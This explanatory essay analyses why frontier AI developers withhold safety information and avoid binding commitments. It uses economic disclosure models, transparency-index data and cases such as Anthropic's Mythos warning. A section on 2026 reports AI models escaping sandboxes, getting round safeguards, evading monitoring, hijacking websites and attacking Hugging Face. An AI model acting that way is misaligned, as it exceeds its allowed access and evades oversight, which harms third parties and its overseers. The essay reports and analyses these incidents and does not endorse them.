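# Why AI Developers Withhold Information and Avoid Binding Commitments, and What This Does to Cooperation on AI Governance

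## The information and the choices at stake

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know a great deal about their models that rivals, governments and the public do not, and the law still lets them decide how much of it to disclose. They also decide how much to restrict in advance what they can do later. AI governance, the mix of laws, agreements and company policies that guides how people build and use AI, depends heavily on both decisions.

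Suppose a company is testing a new model before release and finds that the model can discover unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, and can write programs that exploit them. Nobody outside the company knows this. The company could tell a government testing institute, the firms that make the software, rival developers whose next models may have the same ability, the public, or no one. It must also decide whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, let only its own staff use it, or shelve it. It could promise now, for example, that it will not release the model until the safeguards have passed a stated test, or it could promise nothing and keep its options open.

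Companies have already come close to this position. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. They also said that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

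### Telling and promising

Disclosure means giving information to someone outside the company, publicly or in confidence. A commitment limits what the company may do later. A company can do either without the other. It may publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day, or shelve the model without telling anyone why.

In practice the two decisions depend on each other, because outsiders cannot rely on a promise they cannot check. If a company promises not to release a model until its safeguards have passed a test, anyone can see whether the model has been released, but only the company has run the test, chosen how hard to make it and seen the score. A regulator without access to the results therefore cannot tell whether the company kept its promise. The regulator needs verifiable evidence, meaning information the receiver can check, so that the company can withhold it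 but cannot fake it. The company could provide such evidence by giving outside testers a copy of the model to attack for themselves, but not by issuing a press release.

Disclosure limits a company a little even when it has promised nothing. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosures leave a record that outsiders can use to assess later claims and practices. A company that has published how it tested this year's model will find it harder to test next year's model less carefully without anyone noticing.

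Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that another does not, as when the seller of a house knows that the cellar floods in winter and a buyer viewing it in August does not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and much of this stays inside the company. Outsiders cannot easily find it out by building the same model, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Disclosure would not fill every gap, because developers themselves cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model.

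A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because whoever made it would lose something by breaking it or is unable to break it. For example, a builder's promise to finish a roof by October is credible if the builder has signed a contract to pay the client for every day of delay and the client can check whether the roof is finished.

### The parties

The developers compete but also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. In *Our mission*, the Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that works on safety practices and information sharing and does not lobby. It was founded in 2023. Its members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. In mid-2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. To join, a firm must show, among other things, that it may delay or suspend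 a model because of its safety reviews.

Two government institutes that test AI models, one American and one British, are important to this subject. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that in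 November 2026 it had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after release.

Legislators write the laws that require developers to disclose information, and they question the agencies that receive it. Investors fund model training and expect a return, so a promise to forgo sales affects them directly. Mills notes that Anthropic has gone public, which means more people have a financial stake in its promises.

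Employees have inside knowledge but do not control what the company does with it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from sharing it themselves. Several jurisdictions have since passed disclosure laws.

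Civil society here means independent researchers, non-profit groups, journalists and others outside government and industry. They are useful to everyone else mainly because they can check what companies claim. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, complained that the companies assess their own work.

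### What a developer knows

Many groups outside an AI company want its test results. These include results from evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. Testing institutes need the results to judge risks to national security. People who must prepare defences need them too. Transformer argued that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials have to hear of it at once. Governments also buy AI, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says they need information to use it with due diligence.

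A test score alone is often not enough to judge a model's risk. An analyst quoted in Transformer, for example, could not tell from OpenAI's tests of its o1-preview model whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. Developers frequently give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST (2026). This lets evaluators see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

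Incident reports concern what has already gone wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) counts deaths and serious injuries, damage to infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches as incidents, along with near misses, in which the harm did not occur. Regulators want such reports so that they can respond to new risks. Other developers want them because their own models may have the same fault. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority after the event. Developers share information with each other through a separate channel. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them and "capabilities of concern", which would include the hacking ability in the opening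 example.

Developers build a model from training data, computing power and methods. Researchers and auditors ask about the data because it strongly affects how the model behaves, and copyright holders ask whether their work is in it. The amount of computing power, or "compute", gives a rough idea of how capable a coming model may be, which interests both governments and rivals. Methods, such as the model's design and training techniques, interest rivals most. Kolt and colleagues would therefore send details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments, and would let other developers and independent experts see information about risks and safeguards. They concede that the line is hard to draw. A technique that makes a model behave as intended is both a safety measure and a product improvement, and they leave it unclear who should receive the details.

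AI companies release some models late and never release others. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first. Charnock and colleagues prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. Under the narrower definition, a model that helps train its successor would no longer count as internally deployed once the public could use it.

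The information outsiders want about internal models depends on the work those models do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists use cases, evaluation results and incident reports as the minimum needed for oversight. Charnock and colleagues ask more specifically whether the models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a human steering them, and what proportion of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. These questions reflect the worry that a faulty or compromised model could distort safety research or corrupt the next model's training data without anyone outside the company being able to notice.

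Plans are the least reliable kind of information, since a company can change them and an honest forecast can be wrong. Governments want to know about upcoming training runs and expected uses so they can prepare. Independent experts ask for the company's own projections of risk over the coming months and years, and for the measures it intends to take. Investors want launch dates and expected revenue, which a rival would also like to know.

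### What a developer can give up

A company can promise to limit itself in many ways, and outsiders must see more to check some of these promises than others. The table lists five choices that recur in the debate.

| Choice | What a promise might be | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | No release until safeguards pass a stated test | The test results; the release itself is public |
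| Training a larger model | No training run above a stated amount of compute | Records of computer use, or access to data centres |
| Selling to the military | No sales to armed forces, or none for weapons | Contracts, some of them secret, and knowledge of how the customer uses the model |
| Keeping all profits | A cap on investors' returns, or a public share of very large profits | Audited accounts and the legal terms |
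| Changing its own rules | No change to a safety policy without notice or outside consent | Every version of the policy, and knowledge of who may amend it |

Developers have put promises about release and training into their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will test for and respond to dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the 2025 versions of these frameworks. Meta's rule was not to release a model in its "high" risk tier and to stop developing one in its "critical" tier. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at its own "critical" level until safeguards and security controls met a stated standard. These are conditional commitments, which bind only if a stated condition is met. Here the condition is an event, such as a model reaching a risk tier. In other cases it is that specified parties make the same commitment.

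A promise about release also doesn't cover the risks from models that a company keeps internal. The company may still run thousands of copies of a dangerous model for its own research, and thieves may steal it. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A company that can change its own rules gives up little by making any other promise. If it pledges never to sell to armed forces but can rewrite the pledge at any time, it has only stated its present intention. The pledge still has some value, because customers and staff may object to a change, but it is far less binding than a builder's contract.

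How much someone gives up by keeping a promise depends partly on what everyone else does. The shopkeepers on a street might all prefer to close on Sundays. If they all did, customers would come on Saturday instead and nobody would lose much trade. But a shop that closed alone would lose its Sunday customers to the others, so they all stay open. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each has reason not to act alone. A developer that delays a model for further testing likewise risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and governments may hesitate over safety rules if they think other countries will not adopt comparable ones. One solution for the shopkeepers is a conditional commitment, in which each agrees to close if the rest do, but someone then has to check that the shops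 are closed on Sundays.

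## Why developers withhold information, and how much they publish

When a company withholds a test result, outsiders can still draw conclusions from its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed that under certain conditions almost no company could gain by withholding information. AI developers withhold a lot of information, so some of those conditions must not hold for them.

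### Why silence should not pay

In a simple hypothetical case, many AI developers have each tested their latest model and received a safety score. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer can prove its score at no cost but cannot fake it. Customers and regulators know that every developer has run the test, and they treat a developer better the higher they believe its score is.

Suppose that at first nobody publishes. Outsiders then estimate every company's score at the average, 50. A company that scored 80 is underrated, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. The companies that remain silent now have scores between 0 and 50, so outsiders lower their estimate for them to 25. A company that scored 40 then gains by publishing too. Once everyone above 25 has published, the average among silent companies falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a company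 with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

The same argument can be written algebraically. If all companies below a cutoff *t* stay silent, outsiders assume each is at the group's average, *t*/2. A company right at the cutoff would be rated *t* if it published, which is more than *t*/2 unless *t* is zero, so no cutoff above zero can last.

If developers behaved like this, governments would hardly need to require disclosure. They could make sure that outsiders were able to check test results, and companies would publish the results voluntarily. But the argument assumes that publishing has no drawbacks for the developer and that outsiders know there is something to publish. It also assumes that everyone agrees which results are good, which is often untrue for AI. A high score on a hacking test may attract a security firm as a customer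 but alarm a regulator.

### Why it pays anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a cost, companies with sufficiently unfavorable information withhold it. For an AI developer this is mainly a proprietary cost, the loss it suffers when rivals or opponents use what it disclosed. If the cost *c* is measured in points of the safety score, *c* = 20 means that publishing hurts the company as much as a 20-point fall in the score outsiders believe it has. A company at the cutoff score *t* now gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so with a cost of 20, every company that scored below 40 stays silent.

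Outsiders assume each silent company scored 20, the average for that group. A company that scored 50 loses 20 points by publishing and ends up with 30, which is still better than 20, so it publishes. A company that scored 30 would end up with 10, so it stays silent, even though outsiders then underestimate it. If publishing takes away 50 points or more, no company publishes.

The cost of disclosure can differ between companies. *Random Disclosure Costs*, a theory paper from October 2026, shows that full disclosure remains possible if and only if no company's cost exceeds the value of what it would reveal. If the cost were always a fifth of the score, a company that scored 5 would face a cost of only 1, and all companies would still end up disclosing. For AI developers, the cost probably rises as the score falls, because the worst results are the most likely to bring lawsuits and hostile headlines.

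Ronald Dye in 1985 dropped the assumption that outsiders know the company has something to disclose. Let disclosure be free again, but suppose outsiders think it 50% likely that any given company ran no test. A company without a result cannot prove that it has none. Out of 100 companies, then, 50 have no result, and outsiders expect these to be average, at 50. Among the 50 that did run the test, those below the cutoff hide among the untested. There are *t*/2 of them, and their average score is also *t*/2. The cutoff is the score that equals the average of this whole silent group:

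(50 × 50 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) ÷ (50 + *t*/2) = *t*

This simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, which gives a cutoff of about 41. Roughly 21 companies withhold a poor result, 50 have no result, and outsiders treat all 71 as if they had scored 41.

Companies also have less reason to test under these conditions. If outsiders treated silence as a score of 0, a company with no result could expect to gain 50 points by testing, since the average score is 50. In Dye's case, outsiders treat silence as a score of 41. A company that tests can publish a higher score and hide a lower one, which is worth about 59 on average, so testing gains it only about 17 points. A company that already suspects its score is below 41 gains nothing by testing, and if the result might surface later in court, it would prefer not to test.

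An AI developer may well face both problems at once, and together they produce more silence than either does alone.

| Cost of publishing | Chance that a company ran no test | Companies stay silent below | Score outsiders assign to silence | Companies in 100 that publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 0% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 | 50% | 41 | 41 | 29 |
| 20 | 50% | 63 | 43 | 19 |

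The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real developer. They also depend on outsiders understanding exactly what a company publishes. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), investors read disclosures imperfectly, and every company discloses as long as the cost is low enough. Investors who can't read a bad result precisely assume the company is closer to average than it is, but when almost every other company has disclosed, they assume a silent one is among the very worst. This might describe AI test results, which are hard to interpret, except that publishing them is usually costly.

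### What publishing costs a developer

Rivals can use much of what a developer publishes. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly measurement of how much AI companies make public, companies may keep the details of their huge investments in computing power secret because they see them as a core advantage over competitors. Google DeepMind has put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

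Safety knowledge can be a trade secret too. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues. People who worked at the car companies said that safety knowledge gave a company an edge, and that sharing crash data might reveal how its software was built. The essay suggests that AI developers may withhold safety knowledge for similar reasons, and calls this "safety hoarding". A reputation as the only safe developer can help a company win corporate customers, and the company will be ready before its rivals if regulation tightens.

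Published information can also be used against a developer in court. A developer that lists its training data gives copyright holders the evidence they need to sue. Anthropic settled one copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted nearly 30 such suits against developers. The paper adds that records of how a model behaves in use could expose a company to liability. A published test result can show that the company knew of a fault before the fault hurt anyone.

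Strauss and colleagues also think that companies have reason not to study, let alone publicise, problems that could affect how regulators treat their products. Successful research can also be awkward to publish. If a developer publishes a technique that would make its models safer but is too expensive to use, critics will ask why the developer isn't using it.

It is harder to establish how much the fear of bad publicity matters, because the evidence is mostly staff accounts, and these differ. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who works there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on such risks, but added that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. At Anthropic, one researcher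 said in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said later that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams often weighed the usefulness of the research against the effort of publishing it. These accounts show that companies keep some safety research to themselves, but not how much or why.

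Some details, such as instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, help attackers. Some safety research also shows how to make models more capable, and a published warning can show rivals what is now possible.

Safety work may also go unpublished because writing a good paper takes weeks, which a team under pressure to ship a model may not have. According to the essay, ordinary reasons like this probably explain most unpublished safety work. Outsiders can't tell whether a team didn't publish because it was busy or because of legal concerns.

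### Telling good reasons from pretexts

The public benefits from some of this silence. Nobody outside the company needs a working method for defeating a model's safeguards while the model is still on sale, and users don't want their conversations published. Preliminary findings can cause false alarms, which may justify a short delay. Protecting trade secrets is harder to justify. Some secrecy encourages invention, because a company will spend less on research if rivals can copy the results for free, but when the research makes models safer, the public benefits if rivals copy it. Fear of lawsuits, new rules or bad press is the weakest reason for the public to accept, because it withholds information from people who were harmed or who would have to write the rules.

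Companies are likely to give the respectable reason whatever their real motive. One way to check is to ask who could receive the information safely. If a developer worries that criminals will read about a flaw, that is a good reason not to publish it on its website, but a much weaker reason not to tell government testers or the firm whose software has the flaw. Officials may leak, so refusing to tell them doesn't prove bad faith, but the company should then give a better explanation.

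How much the company withholds, and for how long, also matters. It can report that testers got past its safeguards, how serious the problem was and whether it has fixed it, without explaining how they did it. Once it has fixed the flaw, it has little reason left for secrecy.

When Wan and colleagues asked companies to take part in their 2025 survey, one replied that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell mainly to businesses, but the three most transparent companies that year all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both published enough about how they protect their models from theft to satisfy Wan and colleagues, who think this much disclosure does little or no harm to security.

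What a company publishes may also suggest that its reason for withholding other information is a pretext. Twelve of the 13 companies in the survey published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Some tests measure both capability and risk, since a model that is good at finding software flaws is both useful and dangerous. A developer that advertises a high score on such a test in its launch announcement cannot easily argue that the score is too dangerous to include in a safety report.

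### Managing what anyone can know

Besides deciding whether to share a result, a company has a good deal of influence over whether the result exists and whether people believe it. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) describes four ways in which companies can obstruct knowledge of the risks they create. They can influence what research is done and how, control who sees it inside and outside the company, shape how far people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging a risk at all. The paper draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries.

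AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes how tobacco companies spent decades producing "evidence" to cast doubt on the harm that smoking does. With drugs, the familiar problem is that companies leave trial results unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 that of 38 antidepressant trials the American drug regulator judged positive, 37 appeared in medical journals. Of the 36 it judged negative or doubtful, 22 never appeared and 11 more appeared in a form that made the drug look effective, so a doctor who read every published trial would still have had the wrong idea of how well the drugs worked. In the chemical industry, DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $16.5 million to settle US government allegations that it had failed to report what it knew about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon.

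The comparison with AI has limits. Some AI developers publish alarming findings about their own models, which tobacco companies did not do with cigarettes. And much of the missing information about AI doesn't exist yet because nobody has studied it.

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure that gap by examining 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies concentrated on testing models and making them behave as intended before release. Only 4% of their papers covered high-stakes issues that arise in use, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion or invented answers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, and they may be partly right. But the figure was only 6% for the universities, which don't sell chatbots. A more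 likely common cause is that the companies hold the records of how people use the models and academics can't get them, so withholding this data also keeps others from producing evidence.

Two of the remedies Ezell and Bucknall list closely match the theory. If the law required companies to run certain experiments, outsiders would know that results existed, and a company could not conceal its results by passing as one that had not run the tests. If the law widened legal privilege, so that a candid risk assessment was harder to use against the company that wrote it, disclosure would be less risky. Companies can also use privilege to hide information, which is presumably why the list includes limits on confidentiality.

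### How much developers publish

Wan and colleagues' Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public, from the size of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. The average score across the 13 companies in the 2025 edition was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, when the Index began. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far. Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney shared last place with 14.

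The topics vary widely around the average. The explanations in the table come from Wan and colleagues and match the drawbacks described above fairly well.

| Topic | Average share of available points | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Copyright suits |
| Computing power used for training | 26% | Value to rivals |
| Risks | 32% | Suits from people and firms the model harms |
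| Capabilities | 40% | Good results help to sell the model |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% | Customers need it, and clear terms of use help in court |
| Rules for acceptable use | 69% | Regulators and customers expect them |

Even where companies publish test results, outsiders can do little to check them. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. No company said how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer it was trained on.

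The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the survey (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, in a group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues plausibly conjecture that these firms want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to be much more open than one another. If they are right, a company benefits from publishing enough to avoid looking bad but gains very little from publishing more.

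Wan and colleagues also argue that openness is largely a matter of choice, because on nearly every topic some companies disclose almost everything and others nothing. But the highest-scoring companies have less to lose than the Forum's members if a rival learns their methods. IBM told them that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer, another high scorer, reported $7 million to $8 million, while a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions. IBM's and Writer's business customers may well ask for the details, too. Wan and colleagues also observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could do so with as little loss.

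The fall from 58 to about 40 overstates how much companies changed, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between the two editions. Fifty-five were new, and Wan and colleagues modified, split or merged the rest, often making them stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for saying in general terms what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

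Wan and colleagues also gathered information differently in 2025. In 2024 every company in the Index prepared its own report, and these reports disclosed information on an average of 16.6 items that the company had not made public before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only seven of the 23 companies approached in 2025 sent a report, or 30%, down from 74% in 2024. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help them look up the information for the other six companies in the 2025 Index. Companies that don't write their own reports tend to score lower.

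The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and scored between 14 and 32. Without them the average would have been about 49.

But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. Rankings within a single year are also safer to compare, because every company faces the same questions. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. Both submitted their own reports in 2025, so the change in how Wan and colleagues collected information doesn't explain their fall.

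The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also says that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, but it seems to be repeating the same finding rather than reporting a second measurement. It adds that reports of AI incidents are increasing.

### What came out in 2026

An index of published information leaves out whatever companies never disclose. Journalists uncovered some of what was missing in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, relying on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved. Models had got round their safeguards, escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments),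 hijacked websites and tried to evade monitoring. Many of these incidents were not yet public.

The number may be less alarming than it sounds. It includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. As far as anyone knew, most of the incidents had harmed nobody. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and if models misbehave in 2% of a million runs, there will be 20,000 incidents. Outsiders need to know the rate of misbehavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. Anthropic had published such figures for its model Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not solve the task any other way.

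If the public compares developers only by raw counts of misbehaviour, developers also have less reason to look for it. A developer that monitors every test will find more misbehaviour than one that monitors a few, and so will look worse. The same weak incentive to test appears in Dye's model.

Warnings from staff had stayed inside the company as well. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes emails sent months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no new precautions. Independent researchers also found bugs that let them read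 OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' chats. They said the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI's staff have had concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

OpenAI denies ignoring such warnings. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times article, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that researchers report. He also conceded that the company needed to improve its safety work faster. Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to the same summary, have disclosed cases in which their own most powerful systems left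 a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge.

The emails also bear on another part of Dye's model, outsiders' estimate of the chance that a company has nothing to report. Before the summer of 2026, outsiders could reasonably have believed that OpenAI had no serious incidents or internal warnings to report. That was much harder to believe after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI then disclosed more episodes, including the leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. In the worked example, if outsiders' estimate falls from 50% to 10%, the cutoff for silence drops from 41 to 24, so the company discloses more. OpenAI's later disclosures fit this pattern, but journalists and outside researchers were also investigating the company, and it may simply have preferred to break the news itself.

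Companies are more willing to disclose danger in general terms. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a broad warning gives a company some protection if shareholders later complain that nobody told them, without giving rivals, regulators or plaintiffs anything they could use. It also contains no test result that anyone could check.

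## How a safety warning can speed up a rival

A test result can be useful to a rival even if it contains nothing the rival could copy. When a developer warns that its new model is dangerous, the warning reaches the software firms, security teams and officials who can reduce the danger. Competitors also see it and learn that the developer may be ahead of them.

### The Mythos Preview warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.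 For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known. But it included the model's benchmark scores in the same announcement, so rivals could see how far Anthropic had advanced.

Defenders made some use of the head start. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws found with its models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and knew of 629 that they had patched. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones. Sceptics still thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. A rival catching up that quickly doesn't show that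 the danger was imaginary.

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the way Anthropic had presented it "fear-based marketing" on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. The economist Haotian Ding quotes the remark in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) as an example of how a competitor may see a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance.

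OpenAI also acted quickly. On 14 April it gave vetted security specialists a version of its current model with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's warning, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported. The British institute found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview had completed it in three, and no earlier model had completed it at all, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's head of red-teaming had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release something comparable.

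The public record does not show that the warning changed OpenAI's schedule. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's programme for security specialists on 5 February, two months before Anthropic's warning. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presented the programme's expansion as preparation for OpenAI's own coming models. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), published on the day of the warning, cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. Fortune (2026) saw the release of GPT-5.5 just six weeks after GPT-5.4 as a sign of fierce competition for business customers. OpenAI may have brought the launch forward by a few days or weeks because of Mythos, but only its internal plans could show that.

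There is better evidence of OpenAI reacting to news of a rival's progress without a safety warning. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. It started its own attempt that day, partly because of the rumours and partly because its newest internal model was performing well, and its agents solved one of the problems in 88 hours. The episode shows that a rumour can help redirect a developer's effort, although a mathematics project is not the kind of hurried research that a safety warning might provoke.

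### What each developer knows and wants

Ding models a single warning and a single response. Developer A tests its latest system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether it is advanced, meaning that it has passed a technical milestone. Its competitor, developer B, knows neither what A's tests found nor whether A is advanced. In the paper's numerical example, 20% of projects produce evidence of a dangerous capability. A is advanced in 70% of those cases but in only 10% of the rest, because more capable systems are more likely to be dangerous.

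If A has a dangerous finding, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves the danger exists, and defenders respond, for instance by patching software. Unlike Anthropic's announcement, the warning contains no benchmark scores or other direct evidence of A's progress. Ding leaves these out to see whether the warning alone can lead a rival to speed up. B then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, perhaps by starting a training run early.

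B gains 10 from accelerating if A is advanced, because B can still catch up and win customers, but gains nothing otherwise. Accelerating also reduces B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if the danger is real, because hurried research makes an accident more likely and an accident would hurt B too. Without any news, B puts the chance that A is advanced at 22% and would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating. After a warning, B knows that the danger is real, so the reduction is 6 and accelerating is worthwhile only if A is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

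Suppose A gains 4 in total from reporting, including the benefit of a safer world and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers reduces this gain by an amount between 0 and 12, with all values equally likely. If B accelerates, A also loses 3 if A is advanced and 1 if it is not, since an advanced developer has a valuable lead to lose. This loss is a proprietary cost, and it gives advanced developers the most reason to keep quiet, whereas in simpler disclosure models the companies with poor results do so.

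### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

If B ignored warnings, both kinds of developer would report whenever their cost was below 4, which is a third of the time, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers. Since that share is above 60%, B would do better to accelerate than to ignore the warning.

Now suppose B accelerated after every warning. An advanced developer would report a dangerous finding only if its cost was below 4 − 3 = 1, and any other developer only if its cost was below 4 − 1 = 3. Among developers with such a finding, 8% of the advanced ones and 25% of the others would report it. Only 44% of warnings would come from advanced developers, so B would do better to ignore the warnings.

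The stable outcome is in between. If B accelerates with probability *x*, advanced developers report when their cost is below 4 − 3*x* and others when it is below 4 − *x*. B is willing to accelerate some of the time only if exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers:

0.7(4 − 3*x*) ÷ [0.7(4 − 3*x*) + 0.3(4 − *x*)] = 0.6

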